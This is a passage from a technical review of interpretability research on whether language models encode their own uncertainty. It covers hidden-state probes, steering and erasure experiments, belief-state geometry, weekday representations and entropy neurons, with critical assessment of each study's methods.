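TruthfulQA is unusually hard for methods that rely on the model's output because its questions involve misconceptions. Across four models, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.44 to 0.64 for P(True), 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.80 to 0.94 for probes. The probes' advantage mostly disappeared on other datasets. The table shows results for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, science exam questions (SciQ), factual claims (FEVER) and questions about everyday life (CommonsenseQA).

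| Dataset | P(True) | Two averages from the same dataset | Probe trained on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.48 | 0.93 | – |
| SciQ | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| FEVER | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

On the three ordinary datasets, P(True), which asks the model whether an answer is true, worked about as well as using the model's hidden states and much better than a probe trained on TruthfulQA. It also needs no labelled examples.

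Probes generally transferred poorly to other datasets. For eight models, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on the other three datasets. Training probes on several datasets together and testing them on one left out raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. Mistral-7B improved most, from 0.39 to 0.81. The three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56, but they are smaller than the others and not instruction-tuned, so we can't tell which difference matters. The best jointly trained probe had an average of 0.905 on Qwen2-7B, which was still lower than the P(True) average of 0.936 on the same three datasets.

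On HaluEval's right and invented answers, a probe trained on TruthfulQA did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98 or more. An AUROC of 0.18 means that the probe usually ranks wrong answers above right ones. Reversing its scores would give 0.82, so the probe picks up a strong signal but ranks the answers in the wrong order. Using such a probe as a safety tool could be worse than using none, because it would tend to approve wrong answers.

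### Steering, erasure and alignment search

The paper presents three further experiments as causal evidence. Only the steering experiment changes the hidden states while the model runs and examines its answers.

The researchers learned a direction from 200 TruthfulQA questions and added it to the hidden states while Qwen2-7B answered the other 617. The model's error rate was 56% without steering. It rose to 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and fell to 52% with the strongest push towards "correct", a difference of 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 points the other way, and a direction at right angles to the learned one changed it by 0.3 points. Across six models, the learned direction's total effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

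The effect is convincing for only some of these models. In Gemma-2-2B, the learned direction reduced errors by 2.8 points, while the two control directions increased them by 3.1 and 4.5 points. The paper reports a specific effect of 7.3 points, which is the 2.8-point reduction plus the 4.5-point increase from one of the controls. But the learned direction changed the error rate less than either control did, and 2.8 points is about one standard error for the difference between two independent samples of 617 answers.

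Word overlap is also a weak measure of correctness. An answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the dataset's right answers than with its wrong ones. A direction that made the model deny claims more often could improve this score without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers compared word overlap with a language-model judge on 300 answers from Qwen2-7B, the two agreed poorly. They therefore did not report how well their detector works on free-form answers, but the steering results still rely on word overlap.

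The erasure experiment used an algorithm that looks for the direction whose removal most reduces how well linear classifiers can predict the labels. After this direction was removed from the saved hidden states of five models, the AUROC of a new probe fell from between 0.77 and 0.94 to about 0.50. A second method repeatedly trained a probe and removed the direction it had used. After 32 rounds, probes still reached an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.75. This method is less efficient because a probe trained on limited data partly fits noise, so each round may remove an uninformative direction. The results show that linear detection depends heavily on a small part of the hidden state. The experiment did not test whether the models need that part to answer correctly, because no model produced an answer from the altered states.

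The alignment search rotated the saved hidden states and exchanged a few coordinates between a right answer and a wrong one, to find a small set that could reverse a classifier's prediction. Performance peaked with one to five exchanged dimensions, and the paper concludes that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. However, a single dimension did almost as well in all five models, with an AUROC at most 0.011 below the peak. The effect is also on the trained classifier's prediction rather than the model's answer, so the search shows how compactly a classifier can represent the labels but not how many dimensions the model itself uses.

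### Supplied answers and the model's own

The main results of *The Confidence Manifold* concern answers that the researchers supplied. To see how much the source of the answers matters, they used multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, where the model's own answers are easy to score. For Qwen2-7B, the two-average rule had an AUROC of 0.957 on 242 supplied answers and 0.688 on 199 answers that the model chose.

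Such a drop is plausible because a model often rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as unlikely, while its own mistakes are the wrong answers it rates most likely. The score of 0.688 is close to the 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues' probe reached on LLaMA-3-8B's associated errors, on which the model was as confident as on its correct answers.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, studied this difference in three steps. They first reproduced a 2023 experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, in which a small neural network learned to distinguish true from false statements on five topics and then classified statements on a sixth. Azaria and Mitchell had made many of the false statements by random substitution, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". Using hidden states from layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, the network was right 83% of the time.

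Next, Servedio and colleagues replaced the random falsehoods with more plausible ones. They measured a statement's plausibility by its perplexity, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. They kept only falsehoods whose perplexity was less than 10% above that of the true statement, and excluded facts the model seemed not to have learned. Accuracy at layer 16 fell to 74% for the network trained on the original statements and 77% for one trained on the new ones. So the signal does not depend entirely on the falsehoods being implausible.

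Finally, they tested answers that the models wrote themselves. They asked each model every trivia question ten times, used GPT-4o mini to mark the answers, and kept the questions where about half the answers were right. They trained the network on questions from all but one quiz website and tested it on the remaining one. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. The network averaged between 56% and 59% for Llama 2-7B, depending on the layer, and between 56% and 58% for OPT-6.7B.

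This test is strict because the model is right about half the time on every question, so a probe can't succeed by recognising which questions the model finds hard. It has to tell right answers from wrong ones when the model is about equally likely to give either. The low accuracy therefore suggests that these models' hidden states contain little information about correctness beyond how hard the question is. They could still contain a lot of information about uncertainty.

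A probe can also perform poorly because the model knows little about the subject. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, trained probes on the hidden states of six models to predict facts such as years of death or the locations of places. They asked each model for the same fact about 20 times and grouped the questions by how much its answers varied. In most combinations of model and dataset, probes were clearly worse where the answers varied more, with rank correlations often below −0.9. An average over easy and hard questions can therefore hide that a probe is least reliable where the model is most uncertain.

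### Probes whose target is uncertainty

Researchers can study uncertainty itself by training a classifier to predict it instead of correctness. Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, are the best-known example. Researchers sample many answers to each training question, compute their semantic entropy, and divide the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups. A linear classifier then learns to predict a question's group from a hidden state. Once the classifier is trained, the language model doesn't have to generate any answers, so the method takes much less computation than measuring semantic entropy directly.

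In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with several others on seven models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took the hidden state at the end of each question. The questions came from TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, and a version of the exam benchmark MMLU without answer options. They used 4,000 questions from each dataset for training and 1,000 for testing. The table shows the average AUROC for predicting whether the model's answer would be wrong.

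| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of 32 sampled answers | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Correctness probe | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Predicted distribution of answers | 0.708 | 0.623 |

On TriviaQA, the semantic entropy probe retained 85% of the improvement over chance that sampling provided, without sampling any answers at test time. It was also nearly as good as a probe trained on correctness. This suggests that when a correctness probe reads the hidden states before the model answers a TriviaQA question, much of what it learns may be how uncertain the model is. But these scores measure how well the methods predict errors, so they don't directly show how accurately the probe predicts semantic entropy.

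*The Confidence Manifold*, however, found that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The average semantic entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, so the model gave nearly the same answer every time, whether it was right or wrong. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss most confident errors.

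Phillips and colleagues developed the method in the last row of the table. They converted each sampled answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and trained a small network to predict the distribution of these vectors from the model's hidden state. A wide predicted distribution indicates uncertainty. On TriviaQA, the prediction identified errors slightly better than the actual spread of the 32 sampled vectors, which had an AUROC of 0.699.

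Phillips and colleagues suggest that the network's prediction outperforms the sampled spread it predicts partly because the spread is 0 whenever the model repeats one answer. If a model always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia but gives varying answers to similar questions about capitals, the network can still predict some uncertainty for Australia. This may help it identify confident errors. The network may therefore have learned which types of question are hard for the model, rather than how uncertain the model is about a particular question.

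The predicted distribution distinguished the model's answer from a random answer to another question with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99, but it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.62. The hidden state at the end of a question therefore contains much more information about what sort of answer will follow than about whether that answer will be right.

Uncertainty can also change while a model writes. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues measured this in step-by-step solutions that Llama-3.2-3B wrote to ten algebra problems. At each token, they replaced the next token with likely alternatives, let the model finish its solution many times, and recorded the final answers. This gave them a probability distribution over final answers at each token. They trained linear probes to predict that distribution from the hidden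 state at the same token.

The error of the predictions is their KL divergence from the true distribution, which is 0 for a perfect match. Always predicting equal probabilities gave an error of 1.53, and always choosing the most common answer gave 0.85. A probe on Llama's layer 8 reduced the error to 0.11. To check how much of this came from the text alone, probes were also trained on the hidden states of another model, Gemma-2-2B, as it read the same solutions. Their error was 0.19. Most of the information was therefore available from the text, but using Llama's own hidden states reduced the remaining error by about 40%.

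This control gives some evidence that the model's hidden states contain information that the written text does not reveal. But Gemma is a smaller model from a different family, so its hidden states may represent algebra less well. The researchers also tested the probes on held-out tokens rather than held-out problems. Neighbouring tokens in a solution usually have similar hidden states and similar distributions of final answers, so a probe could succeed by interpolating between them. A test on new problems would show whether the probe had learned anything more general.

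Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe how uncertainty can be lost when one component of an AI system passes its result to another. Suppose a model chooses between three search queries, with probabilities of either 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 or 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If it always picks the most probable query, the next component receives the same text in both cases, with no indication that the second choice was nearly a three-way tie. The researchers call the resulting overconfidence "confidence laundering" and propose passing on information from the hidden states along with the text.

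In one experiment, a small Qwen model searched the web to answer questions that require combining several facts. The researchers sampled 20 complete attempts per question and labelled a question as uncertain if the semantic entropy of its answers was above a threshold. Linear and nonlinear probes predicted these labels from the hidden states at layers 7, 14 and 28, and did better at later layers. Information from the hidden states identified uncertain questions better than the answer alone, a single confidence score or a written description of the uncertainty.

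The result shows that the text loses information about uncertainty, but the output probabilities may still contain it. In the search example, the probabilities show the near-tie directly. We would also expect the improvement at later layers if the probes were mostly recovering the output distribution. A stronger test would pass on all the token probabilities and check whether the hidden states add anything beyond them.

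### One direction or several

If models had a general representation of uncertainty, a probe trained on one kind of question should work on others. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, tested this on 16 datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics, code and other tasks. For each dataset, they trained linear probes to predict whether a model's upcoming answer would be correct. They call the resulting directions "uncertainty vectors", although the training labels record whether answers were correct.

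Across nine models, the classifiers' accuracy at the best layer ranged from 0.44 to 0.89. For Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 0.69 over the 16 datasets. Cohen and colleagues compare these results with a baseline of 0.5, which is appropriate only if right and wrong answers are equally common. If a model gets 70% of the questions wrong, a classifier that always predicts an error has an accuracy of 0.7. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results may also inflate the scores.

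Probes often performed close to chance on datasets other than their own, and the directions from different datasets were almost at right angles. The main exceptions included three sets of mathematical word problems, where probes trained on one set worked well on the others. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the models have several types of uncertainty. They also report that instruction tuning improves both accuracy and transfer, but the accuracy gain is less consistent across models when each dataset's probe uses its best layer. The average then rises from 0.69 to 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B, but is 0.72 for Qwen3-14B with or without instruction tuning.

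Near-zero cosine similarity between two probes' weight vectors is weaker evidence for separate types of uncertainty than it may seem. Probes with weight vectors at right angles can still give nearly the same scores, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the variances along two uncorrelated axes are 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (3, −1). The weight vectors are at right angles, but the correlation between the probes' scores is 0.95, because both scores depend mainly on the first axis. Noise in the training data can also lower the cosine similarity between two probes for the same property. The cosine similarity between two probes trained on separate halves of one dataset would be a useful comparison.

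Poor transfer is better evidence, but measuring it by accuracy can make it look worse than it is. A probe needs a threshold as well as a direction to classify outputs. If the hidden states for code have a different average from those for trivia, a probe trained on trivia might classify every piece of code as wrong even if it ranks the pieces correctly. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking. *The Confidence Manifold* used AUROC and still found poor transfer, so a misplaced threshold can't be the whole explanation.

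The success of joint training suggests that the directions for different datasets have something in common. *The Confidence Manifold* reports a cosine similarity of only 0.08 between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions. Suppose each dataset's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that dataset, with the specific parts at right angles to each other and to the shared part. A similarity of 0.08 would then mean that the specific part is about 3.4 times as long as the shared one. Averaging several directions keeps the shared part but partly cancels the specific ones, so the cosine similarity with the shared direction would rise from 0.28 for one dataset to 0.45 for three and 0.76 for 16. Nearly perpendicular directions are therefore compatible with a common signal that can be detected only when a probe learns from several tasks.

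The best explanation of these results is probably a fairly weak component shared across tasks, together with stronger components specific to each task. There is little evidence for a single direction that one could find on one dataset and use everywhere. The task-specific components could represent cues that happen to predict errors in one dataset, such as obscure names in trivia or large numbers in arithmetic, rather than types of uncertainty.

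Most of this evidence also concerns correctness. Phillips and colleagues trained networks on TriviaQA or MMLU to predict the spread of a model's answers. They report that the networks' average AUROC for detecting errors fell by only 0.04 to 0.05 when tested on the other dataset. These networks transfer much better than most correctness probes, but their AUROCs were only 0.708 and 0.623 before the drop, and two datasets are too few to establish a general direction. A more direct test would train a semantic entropy probe on each of Cohen and colleagues' 16 datasets and measure how well it ranks outputs by semantic entropy on the others.

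## Experiments in which the right probability is known

The labels for most probes record whether an answer was right, but not how sure the model should have been. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7, nobody can work out whether 0.7 is the right confidence given its training data. Some researchers avoid this by designing the random process that generates the text. They can then calculate the correct probability after every token and compare it with the hidden state at that token.

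### Belief states in a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on text generated by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a few internal states, which I will call modes to avoid confusion with a network's hidden states. At each step it produces a token and either stays in its mode or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the tokens cannot know the mode but can calculate the probability of each one, and this list of probabilities is called the belief state.

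Their main example, the Mess3 process, has three modes and three tokens, A, B and C. Each mode produces its own token about 77% of the time and each of the other two about 11%. The table gives the probability that the process produces an A and ends up in a given mode.

| Current mode | To mode 1 | To mode 2 | To mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
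| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

If b is the belief state, written as a row, and T is the table for the token that has just appeared, Bayes' rule gives

new b = bT / (sum of the entries of bT)

Suppose all three modes are equally likely at first and the first token is A. The first column gives (0.765 + 0.0425 + 0.0425)/3 = 0.283, and the other two columns give 0.025 each. The total is 0.333, which is the probability of seeing an A. Dividing by it gives a belief state of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. The next token can strengthen this belief or undermine it:

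| Tokens so far | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Each belief state is a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty about one mode, and the centre represents equal probabilities for all three. An even split between two modes is the midpoint of an edge. The three midpoints have the same entropy, 0.69, but they are as far from each other as each is from its nearest corners. Even a perfect predictor's uncertain belief states would therefore not occupy a single region.

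The belief states that Mess3 can produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64 numbers per hidden state solely on next-token prediction. They calculated the correct belief state for every possible input and used linear regression to predict it from the last layer's hidden state. The predictions reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

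The researchers tested whether the regression produced the fractal only because its 64 inputs made it flexible enough to draw any shape. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the model's inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the model's inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

For Mess3, part of this result follows from how the output probabilities depend on the belief state. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of mode 1, and the same holds for B with mode 2 and C with mode 3. One can therefore calculate the belief state from the output probabilities. The last hidden state determines those probabilities, so in a well-trained model it must contain the belief state, though a linear map may not be able to recover it.

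In a second process, different belief states can have the same next-token probabilities. The process generates two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and repeats this indefinitely. If an observer knows where a triple starts and has seen its first bit, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the correct next-token probabilities are the same whichever first bit appeared. The belief states still differ because the first bit is needed to predict the third.

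The process has 36 distinct belief states. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the transformer's representations of these states with the distances between the states themselves, and found an R² of 0.95. When they compared the representations with next-token probabilities in the same way, the R² was only 0.31. The model therefore holds information about the process that its current output doesn't express, which a plot of P(True) can't show.

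However, no single layer contained the full geometry. The researchers found it only after joining the hidden states of all layers into one vector. That vector has at least 256 numbers, enough for a linear map to send 36 tight groups of points to almost any arrangement. I therefore think the result is better evidence that the model keeps the belief states apart than that it arranges them in the predicted shape. Shuffling the belief states among the 36 groups, instead of among individual inputs, would test this.

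### One cluster for each alternative

In the experiments above, the transformer could learn one fixed process during training. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) instead used a new hidden Markov model for every sequence, with five modes and five symbols, and listed that model's probabilities at the start of the sequence. The transformer could not have memorised the process, so it had to work out the belief state from the prompt. On sequences of the training length, the entropy of a small transformer's predictions differed from the correct value by an average of 0.000075 bits.

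They also trained Mamba, a network that uses a fixed-size running memory instead of attention. In a comparison of architectures, its average error was 0.024 bits. A plot of its last layer shows five clusters, one for each mode. When they coloured the same points by the entropy of the correct belief state, confidence varied within each cluster.

Colouring this plot only by high and low confidence would have put both colours in all five clusters. A silhouette score comparing confident and uncertain cases would probably have been low, even though the network tracked uncertainty almost perfectly. Failing to find separate confident and uncertain groups is therefore weak evidence that a model does not represent uncertainty.

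Some tasks produce something closer to a single confidence axis. In another task, each sequence has its own secret one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, and reveals one pair at a time. After k pairs, the remaining 20 − k outputs are equally likely, so the correct entropy is log₂(20 − k) bits. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), a companion paper, examines the value vectors, which attention copies from each position. In these controlled tasks, the first principal component of the value vectors explained 84% to 90% of the variance, and its absolute correlation with the correct entropy was above 0.9.

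In the matching task, though, the correct entropy depends only on how many pairs the network has seen, as long as no input repeats. An axis that represented only the number of pairs would therefore track entropy just as well. The Markov task is a better test because the correct entropy can differ greatly between two sequences of the same length.

### Number sequences and curved surfaces

A pretrained language model has not learned these artificial processes, but a prompt can give it samples from a known distribution. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of random integers drawn from a bell curve, and its hidden states traced curves as the mean and spread changed. The model at first gives all integers roughly similar probabilities, and needs about 100 numbers before its probabilities closely match the bell curve.

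In this task, the spread of the bell curve measures uncertainty about the next number. The effect of greater spread on the average hidden state depends on the mean, so moving the hidden state in one fixed direction may not always increase the spread. Sarfati and colleagues found this by measuring how the average hidden state changed with the mean at one spread, and with the spread at one mean. They added the two changes to predict the hidden states for other combinations of mean and spread, but the predictions did not match the measured averages.

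In another test, the mean of the distribution jumped from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000 numbers in a list, while the true spread stayed at 100. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value, but their spread widened sharply and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. During this time, the hidden states moved from one settled region to another through a region of high uncertainty. A plot of only the settled states would show two clusters, in which the model was equally confident but expected different numbers.

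The curved shape also matters for steering. Sarfati and colleagues moved in a straight line from the average last-layer hidden state for a mean of 300 towards the one for a mean of 700. Halfway along, the model should have predicted a bell curve around 500 with a spread of 100, but its predictions were much wider. When they instead followed a smooth curve through the averages for intermediate means, the spread stayed much closer to 100.

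They attribute this to the straight line leaving the surface on which the model's normal hidden states lie, much as a straight line between two points on a circle passes through its interior. But the output layer's arithmetic alone doesn't imply a wider distribution. If we ignore the final normalisation, the halfway state's logits are the average of the logits at the two ends. Averaging the logits of two exact bell curves centred on 300 and 700, each with a spread of 100, gives a bell curve centred on 500 with the same spread.

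One possible explanation is that the model's predictions have thicker tails than a bell curve. An exact bell curve centered on 300 gives the number 700 a probability of about 1 in 750,000. If the model instead gave it 1 in 10,000, and gave 300 the same probability when the mean was 700, then 300 and 700 would each be slightly more likely than 500 at the halfway point. The steered distribution would be very wide, even though both original distributions looked almost perfect. Comparing the model's tails with those of a bell curve would test this.

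Even in this setup, the "right" probability depends on what we assume about the process. Sarfati and colleagues compared the model with a Bayesian observer who assumes all the numbers come from a single bell curve. The model adapted to the switch much faster than this observer. By their formula, the observer would still predict a mean of about 392 and a spread of about 196 at 300 numbers after the switch.

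The model may still have been reasoning well, since an observer who expected occasional switches would also adapt quickly. When the researchers repeated the switch several times, the model's later transitions were faster than its earlier ones, as we would expect if it had learned from the prompt that switches happen. We don't know which assumptions a pretrained model brings to the prompt. Shai and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by training the network on the process itself.

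### Doubt between two weekdays

In several language models, the average hidden states for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a ring. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages at layer 28 of 32. As they moved the hidden state along the curve, the model's probabilities shifted steadily from each day to the next. This suggests that positions between two days on the ring could represent uncertainty between them.

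Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested whether uncertain prompts produce hidden states in those positions. They gave the same model 6,720 sentences that each named two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording expressed one of five levels of preference, from always the first day to always the second, with an even split in the middle. For the layer-28 hidden state at each sentence's final full stop, they measured the angle around the ring and the distance from the centre.

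As the preference became more even, the hidden states moved inwards along a "spoke", Gupta and colleagues' term for the line from the centre to one of the two days. At an even split, the average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than for prompts that fully favoured one day. When the days were two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. The angle to the nearest spoke barely changed. When the prompt favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of the hidden states aligned with that day's spoke, and they moved outwards as the preference grew stronger.

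A belief triangle would suggest a different geometry. If an even split put the hidden state halfway between the two days, its distance from the centre would depend on how far apart the days were. With seven days equally spaced around a circle, that distance would shrink by 10% for neighbouring days, 38% for days two apart and 78% for days three apart. The hidden state would also point midway between the two spokes, instead of staying close to one.

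Averaging can hide this difference. If half the hidden states lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, their average points towards Tuesday, although few of the states do. Gupta and colleagues therefore analysed the two groups separately. They could separate the groups clearly only for days two or three apart, because the groups for neighbouring days overlap.

It is less clear that these prompts create doubt. A flight that usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday has a variable schedule, and the model can represent that variability with high confidence. The spoke pattern also appeared with words such as "certainly" and "perhaps", and with stated odds and percentages, which makes it more plausible that the pattern reflects uncertainty. But hidden states for the numerical wordings lay closer to the centre than those for the verbal ones, so a given distance from the centre doesn't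 correspond to one probability across all wordings.

A weekday is also unlikely to follow the full stop. In similar sentences about a single day, the seven day names together received only about 2% of the next-token probability there. The hidden state may represent the preference expressed in the sentence without the model using that preference to calculate probabilities for the two days.

The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues found may also depend on layer 28 being close to the output. Gupta and colleagues found that when they moved along the ring at layer 2, the response changed in steps, barely changing near each day and changing rapidly between days. This supports their view that the seven days are separate states, although they note that researchers do not yet know how reliably regions where the response barely changes identify the states a model normally uses.

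Wurgaft and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-70B harder questions, which added up to 20 days to a starting day. They grouped the questions by the number of days added: 1 to 5, 6 to 10, 11 to 15 and 16 to 20. Larger additions made the model less certain. At layer 70, each group formed a circle of weekdays, and the circles were stacked into a curved cylinder. Steering around the circles of the first three groups moved the probabilities through the days in order, and entropy was higher in each successive group.

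In this experiment, the prompt fully determines the answer, so a perfect reasoner would have no doubt. The model's uncertainty comes from its difficulty with the calculation, unlike the doubt in sentences about flights. But the researchers grouped the hidden states by the number added, so the long axis of the cylinder could represent that number instead of uncertainty. Comparing questions with the same number but different output entropy would help separate the two.

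Plots of hidden states from question answering usually colour each point by a single measure of uncertainty, which doesn't show which alternatives the model is uncertain between. In the controlled experiments, the arrangement of the hidden states depends on those alternatives. An uncertain state can lie inside a triangle, on a curved surface, partway along a spoke or on another circle in a stack. In most of these cases uncertainty varies by degrees, and using a cut-off to divide the states into confident and uncertain groups would group together states that represent quite different possibilities.

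### Doubt that does not come from the prompt

Such geometry is much harder to find in large models on ordinary text, where nobody can calculate the correct belief state. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), Agarwal, Dalal and Misra looked in several families of pretrained models for the entropy axis they had found in their small networks. They found that position along the main axis of the last layer's value vectors correlated strongly with the entropy of the next token. With prompts from mixed subjects, however, the share of variance explained by the first two components ranged from about 15% in Mistral to 99% in Pythia-410M. With prompts from a single subject, it ranged from about 70% to 95%.

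To compare the axis with known probabilities, the researchers gave models up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word. They calculated a Bayesian posterior from the labels, and the models' positions along the axis correlated strongly with the posterior's entropy. That posterior is correct for an observer who relies only on the labels and the researchers' assumed error rate, but it may not be the right probability for a pretrained model, which has already learned whether most such words are positive. When the researchers removed the axis from one layer of Pythia-410M, the model's calibration did not worsen in proportion, so the axis may mostly be a place where uncertainty is easy to read.

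*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in a large pretrained model. The method groups features that a separate network learned from the model's activations, then looks for shapes with a few corners. Such shapes can arise when several features each cover a different part of a contextual variable, even if the model does not represent a mixture of possibilities. Only one group of features passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

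In most of these experiments, the uncertainty also has a different source than in factual questions. The prompt contains evidence from which the model can infer the mode of a Markov process, the spread of a list of numbers or the preferred day of a flight. A question about Australia's capital contains no such evidence, so any doubt has to come from what the model learned in training. The hidden states could represent that doubt with a quite different geometry.

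Researchers could study this by training a small model on invented facts. For example, 70% of the documents about a fictional country could name one capital and 30% another, with nothing else to show which documents were reliable. The correct probability of each name would then be known, although it could not be inferred from the question. Researchers could also produce confident errors like "Sydney" by including countries for which every document gives the same wrong capital.

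## Whether the model uses the signal: interventions

A network may ignore information about uncertainty that a probe can read from its hidden states, as the entropy axis in Pythia-410M suggests. The claim that a model "encodes its own uncertainty" can therefore mean several things, each harder to show than the one before:

1. The hidden states contain information about uncertainty, so a probe can predict from them how unsure the model is.
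2. They contain more information about uncertainty than the token probabilities do.
3. Later computation uses this information, so changing it changes whether the model hedges, declines or answers.
4. The model evaluates its own answer. After writing "Sydney", it computes how well "Sydney" fits the question, and the result can disagree with the probability that produced the word.

Philosophers who write about neural networks generally require more of a representation than that it carries information. Jacqueline Harding argues that part of a network represents a property only if the network uses the information that part carries about the property, and the part can misrepresent it. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein also list use as a standard for belief in language models, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects.

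If a representation must be able to be wrong, we have to say what a confidence signal represents. High confidence in the wrong answer "Sydney" is an error if the signal represents whether the answer is correct, but it can be accurate if the signal represents the model's own belief.

The idea that a model evaluates its own answer comes from research on human decisions. In a first-order account, the signal that selects an answer also determines confidence in it. In a second-order account, which Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw set out in 2017, confidence comes from a partly independent signal that evaluates the decision. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this difference to the one between recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still recognise that "Sydney" is wrong.

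A purely first-order system can sometimes detect its own errors, contrary to the argument that it can't because it always chooses the answer it is most confident in. For example, a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.4, "Canberra" 0.35 and "Melbourne" 0.25 should write "Sydney", and should also say that "Sydney" is probably wrong. A model's rejection of its own answer therefore shows a second-order signal only if it depends on something that the answer probabilities don't contain.

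### Neurons that flatten the output

Some components change how confident a model's output is without evaluating any answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons", which are in the last feed-forward block and have unusually large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional hidden state to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions.

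They affect the output through the final normalisation, which divides the hidden state by its length. Suppose a neuron adds a vector z to the hidden state x, at right angles to x and in a direction that the unembedding ignores. Leaving aside the small corrections in LayerNorm, this gives

new log-odds = old log-odds × |x| / √(|x|² + |z|²)

If z has the same length as x, all log-odds are divided by 1.41. For example, if the log-odds of "Sydney" over "Canberra" are 2 and all other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of "Sydney" falls from 88% to 80%.

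To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the test with the normalisation factor held constant, which removed much of the effect for entropy neurons but made no significant difference for randomly chosen ones. They found entropy neurons in models from several families, including LLaMA2 7B.

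They also tested GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. The model became much more confident in the second copy, where it could predict each token from the first. When they capped the strongest entropy neuron at its average activation from the first copy, the output entropy fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been acting as a hedge, which slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents a large loss when it is confidently wrong. Attention heads that detect repetition helped activate the neuron.

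Later computation therefore regulates output confidence in these models. But an entropy neuron shrinks all log-odds by the same factor, so it can make the model less certain without changing which token is most probable. If the model always picks the most probable token, the neuron cannot switch its answer from "True" to "False" or make it decline to answer. The repetition signal concerns the text as a whole, not whether a particular answer is right.

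The same study found "token frequency neurons", which adjust each token's logit according to how common the token is. One of them, in Pythia-410M, lowers confidence by moving the output towards overall token frequencies. The model gives common tokens too much probability, so the neuron does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones.

### The token after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the source of the confidence a model states in words. Their main model, Google's open 62-layer Gemma 3 27B, first answered trivia questions. A new prompt then showed it each question and the model's answer, followed by a line break and instructions to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model gave its rating.

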